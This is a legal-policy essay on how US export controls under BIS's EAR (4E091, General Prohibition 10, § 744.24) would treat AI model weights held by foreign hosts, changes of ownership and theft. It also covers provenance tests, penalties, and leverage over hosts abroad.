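Suppose a Singapore cloud company runs a closed Californian model for banks in South-East Asia, using 3,000 chips that each score 4,800. The company has an unlocked copy of the weights. A Chinese group that is not on any US restricted list then buys all its shares. The servers, staff and customers stay the same.

Under the rules of December 2026, the weights would probably be EAR99, and selling the company would probably not by itself require a licence for them. It is not clear that the sale would count as a transfer, because the company is still the end user and the weights have not moved. In § 734.14, BIS counts a change of ownership or control as a reexport for certain spacecraft, which suggests that a change of ownership alone does not count for ordinary items. The US committee that reviews foreign takeovers covers American businesses, so it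 probably could not review the sale.

The chips would cause more immediate trouble. They total 14.4 million points, and the company using them now has a Chinese parent. BIS could argue that the data centre provides significant computing power "to or for" such a company, and that the change of parent needs a licence under § 744.24. The company would reply that it still serves the same banks. It couldn't safely rely on the May guidance, because BIS wrote it before § 744.24 existed. New chips would also be hard to get, because in January 2026 BIS kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China with Chinese parents.

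Now suppose that BIS had restored 4E091 before the sale and had granted the company a licence despite the presumption of denial. The result would depend on what happened after the purchase:

| Event | Revived 4E091, old wording | Revived 4E091 plus a rule modelled on § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| The shares change hands | Probably no new licence | Licence, if BIS lists a change of parent as a change of use |
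| The new parent's engineers open the weights in Singapore | Licence, presumption of denial | The same |
| The company sends a copy to Shanghai | Licence, presumption of denial | The same |
| The laboratory sends the next version | Licence, presumption of denial | The same |
| The banks go on using the model remotely | No licence | Licence, if BIS covers service by a Chinese-owned host |

Under the old wording, the company could keep running an ageing model but could not lawfully share it with its new Chinese owner. That result would be tolerable if the company complied, but the owner could appoint the managers and decide who had the passwords, and US officials might learn of an illegal copy much later or never.

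BIS could deal with this much better in the original licence. The 2025 guidelines already required some data centre operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. A licence for weights could require the same notice before a change of control, so that BIS had time to approve the sale, ask for changes or tell the laboratory to remove the weights. The removal would have to happen before the sale closed, because a 90-day grace period afterwards would let the new owner hold the weights during that time.

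The laboratory should put the same terms in its contract, with a right to end the service and wipe its machines if the company changes hands. Otherwise the company could face a claim from the banks if it stops the service and one from the laboratory if it continues. The Chinese group might also object, because rules from 2021 let China's commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial.

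If the laboratory had kept the keys, it could shut the model down from California without waiting for a court in Singapore. In this example the company has an unlocked copy, so the laboratory would depend on its cooperation. A company that kept the file after a deletion deadline would breach its contract and the licence conditions, even though it had received the weights lawfully.

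## What could it demand of anyone who holds stolen weights?

A thief has no licence or contract with the laboratory to which BIS could attach conditions, as it could for a lawful host. BIS's main tool would be General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in an item when they know that somebody has violated the EAR in connection with it. This can apply to companies that had nothing to do with the theft, such as a cloud provider, a bank or a later buyer. But it requires a violation of the EAR, and now that BIS has deleted 4E091, stealing a general-purpose model may not be one.

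### Is theft an export?

BIS's *Part 734* defines an export without regard to the owner's consent. A hacker in São Paulo who makes a server in Virginia send out a file of weights has caused an export to Brazil. Copying the file from a lawful host in Tokyo would be a reexport. If a Japanese rival stole it without taking it out of Japan, the change of end user would make the theft an in-country transfer.

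Who commits the violation is less obvious. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with authority over sending the item, which doesn't describe a hacker in Brazil. But BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, forbids anyone to cause a violation. Section 734.15(b) also requires permission for any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person", including the use of access information such as a password. A spy who logs in as one of the laboratory's engineers closely matches that description.

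Part 764 also forbids people to "permit" a violation, which could in theory cover a laboratory with careless security. BIS has a good reason not to use it that way, because reporting a violation is generally voluntary and a laboratory that expected punishment might keep quiet.

Theft does not end US jurisdiction over US-origin weights, because the EAR contain no exception for stolen items or for buyers who paid in good faith. (A model that an American laboratory trained in Norway and kept there is usually outside the EAR since November 2026, so General Prohibition 10 would not normally apply to a copy stolen from the Norwegian server.)

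However, an export without a licence is a violation only if it needed one. Under 4E091 covered weights needed a licence for every foreign country, and a thief could hardly have met the conditions of License Exception AIA. If the weights are EAR99, the result depends on who takes them and where:

| Event | 4E091 in force | Today, if EAR99 |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang copies the weights to Brazil | Violation | Probably no export violation |
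| An ordinary retailer copies them to China | Violation | Probably no export violation |
| A company on the Entity List steals them | Violation | Usually a violation |
| Chinese military intelligence steals them | Violation | Violation |
| Anyone copies them to Iran | Violation | Usually a violation |
| The gang gives its copy to another Brazilian company | Violation without a licence, presumption of denial | Usually no licence needed |

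On paper, the rules therefore already cover the most dangerous thieves. Restoring 4E091 would mainly make violations easier to prove. Today BIS would have to show that the weights went to a military intelligence agency, a listed company or an embargoed country, which is hard because state hackers try to hide who they are. Under 4E091, BIS would only have to show that the weights were covered and had gone abroad without permission.

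A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would probably help less, because it binds only the company that receives it.

Anyone who stole covered weights and took them abroad while BIS was not enforcing 4E091, for example in January 2026, still violated the rule as written, even though the law firm Baker McKenzie thought in 2025 that the category had "effectively been removed". General Prohibition 10 has no exception for requirements that BIS later drops.

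BIS took a similar approach to Libya. After the US embargo ended in 2004, BIS continued to regulate goods that had reached the country illegally. Companies that used or serviced them had to file a report within 90 days or, for more sensitive goods, get a licence. It would be hard to defend in court applying the same approach to a rule that officials had publicly refused to enforce, but a cautious host would still not want to hold a copy of the stolen weights.

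### What General Prohibition 10 requires

The prohibition is in § 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, and § 764.2(e) repeats it with small differences. The U.S. Code contains a similar ban, so BIS did not invent the idea. It has four elements:

- **The item** must be subject to the EAR. EAR99 items count.
- **A violation** must have occurred, be about to occur or be somebody's intention, in connection with that item. Theft alone is not enough.
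- **Knowledge** includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. A host that knows a model is stolen, but has no reason to think that taking it abroad needed a licence, may not have the required knowledge.
- **The act** can be almost any dealing, including buying, selling, lending, financing, moving, storing, hiding, using, disposing of or servicing the item, "in whole or in part".

The ban on use matters most for ordinary customers. 4E091 did not restrict people who only sent questions to a model, but a company that knowingly sends questions to a stolen model is arguably using it. General Prohibition 10 applies to use whether or not it counts as an export, so BIS would avoid the main legal dispute over the June 2026 directive.

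The ban also covers financing and servicing, so it reaches companies that never handle the file. A bank would be financing the weights if it lent a start-up money to buy them, knowing that somebody had exported them illegally. A contractor that repairs the servers holding the weights might be servicing them, although that is doubtful if the contractor works only on the machines.

BIS has long read the prohibition as applying to foreigners too. In its provisions on Libya, it wrote that the prohibition covers any person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

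### A Malaysian host receives a warning

Suppose 4E091 is back in force and BIS tells a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that a customer is running a stolen American model. BIS includes convincing evidence. Almost everything the host could do next requires permission:

| What the host does | Allowed without permission? |
|---|---|
| Keeps running the model | No, this is use or service |
| Switches it off but leaves the file on the disk | No, this is storage |
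| Lets the customer download the file | No, this is a transfer, and may be a reexport |
| Moves the file to a hidden machine | No, this is concealment |
| Deletes the file | Arguably not, because this is disposal |
| Sends the file back to the United States | Yes, after notifying BIS |

Read literally, the prohibition bars the host from either keeping the file or deleting it. This makes more sense for physical goods, which a holder might otherwise sell or scrap before investigators arrived. Under § 764.5(g), anyone may report a violation and ask BIS for permission to do something the prohibition forbids. The request must explain how and when the violation happened, describe the item and identify the people involved.

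Returning an item requires only notice. That works well for an aircraft engine, but a host in Kuala Lumpur that sends weights back to California sends a copy and still has the file.

General Prohibition 10 forbids dealings with that file but doesn't require the host to destroy it, hand it over or report it, so BIS can't use the prohibition to order its deletion. Still, since nearly anything the host does with the file needs permission, BIS could let the host keep it briefly as evidence on condition that the host then deletes it and certifies the deletion. The host's safest course would be to stop running the model, seal the file and immediately ask BIS for permission to hold it and then delete it.

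BIS would be very unlikely to punish a host for immediately deleting stolen weights, though investigators might lose evidence. A revived rule could settle the matter by giving every host general permission to seal and delete stolen weights after notifying officials.

### What would this add to the law on theft?

Courts can order deletion more directly. Closed weights are valuable and secret, so they very probably qualify as a trade secret if the laboratory has taken reasonable steps to protect them. Under US law, the owner can sue anyone who acquires or uses a trade secret and knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained improperly. Many other countries have similar laws, and courts in the European Union can order a holder to destroy files containing the secret.

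The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorised access to American computers even when the hacker is abroad. It is much less useful against a company that later buys the stolen weights but had no part in the hacking.

Both bodies of law apply whether or not the weights have an ECCN. But export controls would let BIS act when a laboratory didn't want to sue, perhaps because a trial would expose its poor security. Officials could also pursue a lender or maintenance company that had never seen the weights, which would be difficult under trade secret law.

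The third advantage is that the EAR could reach thefts that happen entirely abroad. The federal trade secret statute covers a foreign person's conduct abroad only if some act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. Hacking a server in Tokyo might not meet that test. Jurisdiction under the EAR depends on the origin of the weights, so the location of the server would not matter.

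Trade secret law is easier to use in one respect, because an owner can win by showing that the holder had "reason to know" of the theft, while BIS has to show at least that the holder was aware of a high probability of an export violation. If BIS doesn't restore the classification, a laboratory whose weights end up with an ordinary criminal in Brazil would do better to hire a trade secret lawyer there than to wait for BIS.

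### The warning about Huawei chips

BIS used to apply General Prohibition 10 mostly to companies that had reported their own illegal exports, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025). Such a company had to stop dealing with the goods until BIS gave it a waiver. In 2022 BIS began to publish a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of US controls. After that, anyone who serviced a listed aircraft could hardly deny knowing of a probable violation.

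In May 2025 BIS did something similar with Chinese chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies everywhere that advanced Chinese chips "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and presumed that the prohibition applied to them.

BIS reached this conclusion by inference:

1. Chinese companies probably design their most advanced chips with US software, or have them made on equipment that depends on US technology.
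2. Sending the design files to the factory, or the finished chips back, therefore probably needed a US licence.
3. Unless somebody had obtained that licence, a violation had probably occurred.

BIS told buyers to confirm with their suppliers that both transfers were authorised. It promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test what it could do. The Hughes Hubbard law firm alert *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) described the presumption as the first of its kind.

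The first public wording was stronger. Hu (2025), in *US warns against Huawei AI chips*, reported that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon updated its press release, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May. In the guidance, BIS wrote only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls. This is easier to defend because BIS had not proved a violation for any particular chip.

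Officials then interpreted the guidance broadly in meetings with industry. According to Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce, they said that supplying any item for a server containing one of the chips, or updating software that supported the chip, could lead to enforcement. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because a company that supplies another part of the server is arguably not using or servicing the chip. This seems right, and a similar objection would protect many suppliers of a data centre that runs stolen weights.

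The clearest effect on foreign companies has been caution. Hamamoto, writing for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, describes businesses whose partners tell them to avoid the 910B but can't give a clear legal reason. China protested the guidance as economic bullying. Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says users can't rely on the licence exceptions for advanced chips because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

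BIS could issue the same kind of warning about a stolen model. It could publish the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents, so hosts could recognise exact copies as mechanics recognise a listed aircraft by its registration number. BIS would have better evidence than it had about Huawei, because a laboratory normally knows who has lawful copies of its weights. BIS could also include the same exemption for testing, so security researchers could examine a suspected copy.

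But a warning can give people knowledge of a violation only if there is one. When BIS warned about Huawei's chips, it could point to existing licence requirements. A similar warning would have little legal effect if a gang had copied EAR99 weights to Brazil.

### The host that says it didn't know

Cloud companies generally don't inspect their customers' files, and General Prohibition 10 doesn't require them to. But BIS applies its guidance on red flags to this prohibition too. Baker McKenzie reports that BIS warned in 2025 against "self-blinding", or avoiding information so as not to need a licence.

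A red flag for stolen weights might be a small customer that runs an extremely capable model and can't explain where it came from. A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence of theft, because models can learn to do this from text on the internet.

Once BIS had published a hash of the stolen weights, a host that stored unencrypted files could easily check them for a match. If the host deliberately avoided checking after other warning signs, a court might well find that it had the required knowledge. A host that held only encrypted files and had no key would have a much better excuse.

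An accusation from a laboratory is harder to judge, particularly if the laboratory competes with the customer. A careful host would ask for evidence.

### How to show where a model came from

The hash can identify an exact copy, but changing a single weight changes the hash. To check for an altered copy, investigators can compare the weights themselves. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine similarity (a measure that is 1 for identical lists) of about 1/√n. For a trillion weights, that is about one in a million, while a lightly fine-tuned copy would score close to 1 against the original. Weights are not purely random, but the gap between an unrelated model and that copy is still very large.

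A thief can defeat a simple comparison of weights by reordering the units within a layer and adjusting the connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in a different order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such disguised copies that matches units by how they respond to inputs. This test worked well in the paper's experiments, but it does not give an exact probability of seeing so much similarity between independently trained models. The paper's simpler methods do give that probability, and they correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

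These methods need the suspect's weights, which a thief will not hand over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. The test gives two models the same prompts and checks whether their next words agree more often than those of unrelated models. On two benchmarks with over 600 models, 5 to 10 per cent of the models it flagged were not derived from the suspected parent, and it missed 10 to 20 per cent of those that were.

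These are good results, but the largest models had only four billion weights. Error rates could be much higher for a frontier model whose thief was trying to hide its origin.

False alarms matter more when stolen models are rare. Suppose a cloud company hosts 1,000 models, of which five derive from stolen weights. A test that catches 85 per cent of stolen models and wrongly flags one per cent of the others would flag about four stolen models and ten others. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged models would be stolen, which falls well short of a "high probability". The company could reasonably use such a test to decide which customers to question, but it shouldn't shut down a customer because of a flag alone.

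Laboratories can also plant a watermark, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt. In January 2024 someone posted a model called miqu online, and users noticed that it resembled models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy.

A match shows shared ancestry, but theft is only one possible explanation. The customer may have a licence, or both models may descend from the same open-weight model. To show a probable violation, BIS would also need the laboratory's records of who had lawful copies, and evidence that the transfer needed a licence.

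### Quantized, fine-tuned and distilled copies

A quantized copy of an American model is almost certainly still a US-origin item, because its weights are the same apart from rounding. Whether a fine-tuned copy is still US-origin is more debatable, as it is for a lawful holder. BIS could point to the words "in whole or in part" in General Prohibition 10, because a host that runs a fine-tuned copy is arguably still using part of the stolen model.

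A holder who argued that the result was a new foreign model with little US content would also have to file a one-time report with BIS before relying on the usual 25 per cent limit for foreign technology mixed with US technology. Few people who had knowingly built a product on stolen weights would want to send BIS their calculation of its US content. An innocent buyer might file a report, but would need to know that the model contained stolen weights.

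Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a company in Brazil uses a stolen model to write training data, trains a new model on that data, and deletes the stolen one. Running the stolen model violated General Prohibition 10 if the company knew of the export violation. But the new model contains none of the stolen weights and would normally be outside the EAR under the current rules, so the company could be free to sell it even if it is liable for running the stolen one.

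Restoring the old rule on foreign-trained weights would change this only if the new model met the definition of 4E091 and the company had trained it on listed chips. If the company had only queried the American model through its normal interface, nobody would have stolen any weights, and General Prohibition 10 would be of little use.

### When the thief publishes the weights

If a thief posts the weights online, the EAR may no longer apply to anyone else who holds them. Under § 734.7, technology counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on freely, and the definition doesn't require the person who posts it to own it. The exceptions for encryption software and firearm files would not normally cover weights.

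The definition includes subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information. A criminal who sold the weights to anyone who wanted them, with no limits on copying, could therefore argue that they were published, but a private sale to three buyers would not count as publication.

A thief who published the weights would still be liable for the original violation, and publishing them to escape the rules could also break the EAR's ban on evasion. But a company that later downloaded the public copy would have a strong defence, because General Prohibition 10 covers only items subject to the EAR, which excludes published technology.

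BIS could reply that the ban in the U.S. Code covers any item "exported or to be exported from the United States", and that a stolen file remains an exported item after someone posts it. The statute can be read that way, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the regulations, which exclude published technology entirely.

A revived rule could stop treating weights as published when someone releases them without the owner's permission. BIS would have to make the same change to the notes in 4E091. Otherwise a leaked frontier model could count as the most advanced published model, raise the Note 2 threshold and remove the license requirement for other laboratories' closed models.

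The exception might also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded telephone call but took no part in the recording. Someone who reposted leaked weights would cite that case. The government would answer that the call concerned a public dispute, whereas people download weights mainly to run the model.

Officials could not realistically pursue everyone who downloaded a leaked model. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta's takedown requests could not undo the leak. With a very large model, BIS would do better to focus on companies that run it commercially, because few individuals have the hardware to run it and a commercial service needs data centres, banks and paying customers.

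## How could the United States enforce these demands abroad?

US officials can't enter a data centre in Kuala Lumpur or seize a server in São Paulo without the local government's help. They can usually withhold something the company hosting the model wants, such as new chips, American software or the next version of the model, but this has much less effect on a company that needs nothing more from the United States.

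| Tool | Does it need a violation? | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Yes | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | Hard to collect abroad |
| Criminal prosecution | Yes, a wilful one | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Officials have to arrest somebody |
| Temporary denial order | Yes, or an imminent one | No dealings in items subject to the EAR for up to 180 days, renewable | Leaves the host's copy where it is |
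| Entity List | No | Usually a licence requirement for anything subject to the EAR | Leaves the host's copy where it is |
| Refusing chip licences | No | Stops the host from expanding | Works only where chips need a licence |
| Pressure on the host's government | No | Trade or chip restrictions on a whole country | Hurts companies that did nothing wrong |

### Fines and prison

The civil maximum of $374,474 per violation, listed in the eCFR, dates from 2025. Agencies normally raise such amounts for inflation every January. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, the 2025 amounts still apply because the government shutdown left agencies without the October 2025 price data required by law. The criminal maximum applies to wilful violations, and ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) points out that it also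 covers dealings in foreign-made items under the foreign direct product rules.

The alternative maximum penalty, twice the transaction's value, suits goods better than weights. A thief pays nothing for the file, and a company may give its sister company a copy for free. BIS would then have to estimate a value or use the fixed maximum. Under the fixed maximum, the penalty for ten free copies, counted as ten violations, would be at most $3.7 million, a small sum for a large cloud company.

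Even when the weights are sold, the maximum penalty may be too low to deter the sale. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so nearly all the revenue is profit. A host that sells an unauthorised copy for $20 million risks a $40 million penalty. If it weighs only the profit against that penalty, the sale is worth the risk unless BIS has a better than even chance of catching the host and collecting the penalty.

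BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026), made a similar complaint about export penalties in general, telling a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that ECRA's maximum penalty was "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Congress, 2025), would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. That would halve the break-even chance in the example to 25 per cent. A committee approved the bill by 44 votes to none in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*).

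Courts in most countries won't collect another government's fines, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ties payment to trade. Its *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) made full payment a condition of every export licence or privilege the German company holds or may want. If Bosch didn't pay, BIS could deny it all export privileges for a year. This is a serious threat to Bosch, but a company with no US trade could ignore it.

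### Denial orders and the Entity List

A denial order forbids the named company to take part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR. It also forbids others to supply the company with such items or to service American equipment it already has. BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation, so this would probably be the best tool against a host that was about to sell a copy. (Most of the denial orders in BIS's statistics are of another kind, which follows a criminal conviction.)

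The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to prove a violation to put a company on the Entity List, and a listing is close to a ban in practice. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* shows that it added 142 names in 2025 and, from April to December, granted only 16 new licences for listed companies, mostly for things like closing down operations in sanctioned countries.

Both tools are more useful before a breach than after one. A listed host still has the weights, and it has less reason to obey because BIS has already carried out its threat. Officials could offer to remove the host from the list if it deleted the weights, but it might secretly keep a copy.

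The Entity List also leaves a gap for cloud services. It restricts items, and computing supplied over a network generally doesn't count as one. Listing a Brazilian company would not by itself forbid an American cloud provider from continuing to rent machines to it, though most providers would drop the customer anyway. Treasury sanctions would close the gap, since they can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all.

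Huawei's history suggests that a determined company can withstand years of US restrictions. BIS added it to the Entity List in May 2019, and six years later Huawei was making AI chips that BIS warned companies worldwide not to use. The restrictions surely slowed Huawei down, but they did not make it do what Washington wanted.

### Chip supply as leverage

A growing data centre needs new chips every year or two, and in some countries it needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to get them. In the November 2026 rule, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule exempted companies with American headquarters or an American parent, subject to reporting. A Malaysian cloud company that also hosts American weights therefore has to apply to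 BIS whenever it expands. BIS could refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the company let officials inspect how it stores the weights.

BIS has less of this leverage over allies. The same rule ended the worldwide licence requirement for chips, so a German company can normally buy them without one, and BIS has no application to refuse. To restrict the company's purchases, BIS would have to put it on the Entity List or send a letter to its supplier. Either step would cover chips made in Taiwan as well as American ones, because BIS still claims jurisdiction over both. But listing a German bank over a badly guarded server would cause a diplomatic row, so officials would hesitate to do it.

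The leverage also depends on how many chips the host needs. The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples fits on 25 chips, and a company that runs only one copy for its own staff can manage for years with the hardware it has. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough, even a large host could do without its American supplier.

### How would BIS find out?

BIS checks some exports in person. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had arrived. Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. There were 11 of these officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned to them, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). If the two figures describe the same staff, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks in the year, or about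 three a week, on goods ranging from machine tools to chips.

The numbers have since grown. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. That money pays for all of BIS's enforcement, at home and abroad. Kessler described the unit as "spread too thin" and asked for this in fiscal year 2027:

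| | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

BIS as a whole had $235 million in 2026 and asked for $450 million, as Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, reported.

More officers would help a good deal with chips, because an inspector can count the servers, compare their serial numbers with the invoice and ask the host to explain any that are missing. Weights are harder to check because copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector who visits the next day finds exactly what the licence describes. The inspector can check the guards, the logs and the limits on outgoing data, which all make theft harder, but a host that wanted to cheat could edit the logs and keep the second copy in another building.

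BIS would probably learn of a breach from somebody else. The laboratory might notice an unusual transfer, or an employee of the host might report it. A customer might recognise the model when a company with no obvious way of training one starts selling access to it. An illicit copy used quietly by a small team might never be discovered.

### Bosch and its sensors

Bosch is the best recent example of a foreign company that broke the US rules on foreign-made items. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two German Bosch subsidiaries sold sensors and car software worth $72.4 million to Huawei without a licence. The products were EAR99, as most model weights probably are today, and Bosch or its foreign contractors made them outside the United States. They fell under the Huawei rule because of the equipment used to make or test them. Bosch admitted all 109 violations.

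The software in the Bosch case is the closest parallel to model weights. One Bosch subsidiary tested each release on foreign-made microcontrollers that were direct products of US technology or software, and BIS called those chips a major component of the "plant" that produced the software. BIS would need similar reasoning to claim jurisdiction over a model trained on chips abroad. Bosch settled, so no court ruled on that reasoning.

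Bosch reported the sales itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). By then the company had ignored several warnings. In August 2020 an employee in Germany confused the Huawei rule with the 25 per cent limit on US content and told the sensor business that it was unaffected. A contractor wrote the next month that it probably was affected. In 2021 a machine supplier asked for a certificate that nothing made on its equipment would go to Huawei, and staff at a Bosch factory signed it. In June 2023 a prospective chip supplier pointed to Seagate's $300 million penalty, and the managing director of the sensor business concluded that the prospective supplier was unsuitable.

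Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of this period its US export control team consisted mainly of two people, only one of whom worked primarily on export controls. Staff later said they had signed some certificates without understanding that the wording referred to Huawei. This is a bad sign for any plan to control weights through certificates, because a bank in Jakarta would presumably understand a rule about model weights no better than Bosch understood a rule about its own factories.

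The penalty was $36.2 million, half the value of the sales and no more than a quarter of the legal maximum. It was about 0.04 per cent of the company's roughly $90 billion annual revenue. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination* said that prosecutors would not bring charges. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, saw the outcome as proof that companies benefit from disclosing and cooperating, which seems right. By comparison, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, paid the legal maximum of $252 million in February 2026 over exports to a company on the Entity List.

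BIS may also have needed Bosch's cooperation to punish the oldest sales. Those sales were past the usual five-year limit by June 2026, so Bosch had presumably agreed to extend it, which a hostile company would not do. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a unanimous vote for a ten-year limit. The longer limit would matter even more for weights, since years may pass before anybody notices that they have been copied.

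### Seagate and the chip smugglers

Seagate's case involved much larger sales of foreign-made goods, about $1.1 billion of hard drives, so its $300 million penalty was around 27 per cent of their value. BIS also required audits and imposed a five-year denial order, which it suspended as long as Seagate complied. The suspended order was a serious threat because Seagate would have struggled to survive without American technology. The case also changed how other companies behaved, as the chip supplier's warning to Bosch shows, but it did not change how Bosch behaved.

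The chip cases concern people accused of hiding what they did. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. In October they charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors have announced no convictions in either case. Less is known about Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that some of the chips may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

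If the Super Micro charges are true, smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of heavy equipment across several borders. They would have needed warehouses, freight companies and false paperwork, any of which could have given investigators a lead. Smuggling two terabytes of model weights would leave fewer leads, because it requires only a disk or a fast connection.

Total civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. A single $95 million settlement with Cadence, an American design software company, made up nearly nine-tenths of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. BIS can penalize a few large companies very heavily, but that doesn't mean it can monitor hundreds of hosts.

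### Governments that help and governments that refuse

In the November 2026 rule, BIS promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new chip controls. It named these possible consequences:

- import restrictions
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for the foreigners involved

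BIS wrote only that it "will consider" these measures, which concern computing power. It could make the same threat over weights, but would find it harder to show that a government had tolerated a breach, because Malaysia, for example, can be expected to notice a warehouse full of servers leaving the country but not a file.

Cooperation with other governments is likely to achieve more. BIS reports that recent trade agreements require several countries to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted strong security conditions in return for chips. A similar deal could cover weights stored in the same buildings as the chips. BIS also acknowledges that it and its allies still disagree about controls on chip-making equipment after years of discussion. Most of these allies would be discussing weights for the first time.

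Allied police would help most readily in cases of stolen weights. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and hacking and theft of trade secrets are crimes almost everywhere. But if a French company gave its sister company a copy of the weights without a US licence, it might not have broken any French law, and France would have little reason to extradite anyone.

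Some governments forbid companies to comply with such demands. China has had a legal basis for doing so since 2021, and in 2026 it told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions on independent oil refineries, according to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions risks. A practitioner Kharon interviewed expected American suppliers to have more trouble getting answers from Chinese customers, though some customers would still cooperate to keep a supplier happy. A Chinese-owned host could face a penalty from BIS for refusing an inspection or from Beijing for agreeing to it.

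The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. ECRA is not among them, so a German host can't use the statute to refuse BIS's demands, although the European Commission could propose adding ECRA. Even then, the statute might not protect a host from commercial pressure to comply. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that had cut off an Iranian bank. The Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States, and the court held that national courts must weigh the statute's purpose against the losses a company would risk by defying the United States.

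### Which hosts would give way?

| Host | What it still needs from the United States | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cloud company in Malaysia | Chips and new versions of the model | Accepts conditions and inspections |
| Large bank in Germany | American customers and dollar payments | Complies, perhaps after complaining to Berlin |
| Small company in Brazil with its own servers and local customers | Very little | May ignore BIS |
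| Chinese laboratory already on the Entity List | Things it can no longer easily get | Ignores BIS |
| Criminal gang | Somewhere to run the model | Hides, or moves to another host |

The tools should work well on the Malaysian company. Losing its chip supply would hurt it far more than selling one copy of the weights could help it, and the laboratory can also refuse to send the next version of the model. The danger is a mistake or a dishonest employee, and BIS could reduce both risks by requiring good security.

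The German bank does not routinely need chip licences that BIS could refuse, but its lawyers would advise it to comply anyway. Banks have paid billions of dollars to settle US sanctions cases, and few would risk a dispute with the US government over a model they could replace.

The small Brazilian company is harder to pressure. BIS could not enforce a fine there, and an Entity listing would have little effect on a company that buys its computers second-hand from a local shop. The shop would also need a licence to sell it American computers, but might not know or care. A lawsuit in Brazil would probably achieve more than anything BIS did. If the weights were stolen and an export violation had occurred, BIS could also warn the company's data centre, bank and internet provider about General Prohibition 10, since some of them probably do business with Americans.

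BIS has already used most of its tools against the Chinese laboratory. It could still list more of the laboratory's suppliers and charge its managers, who would then have to avoid countries that extradite to the United States. Limits on chips would slow the laboratory but not stop it from running a stolen model.
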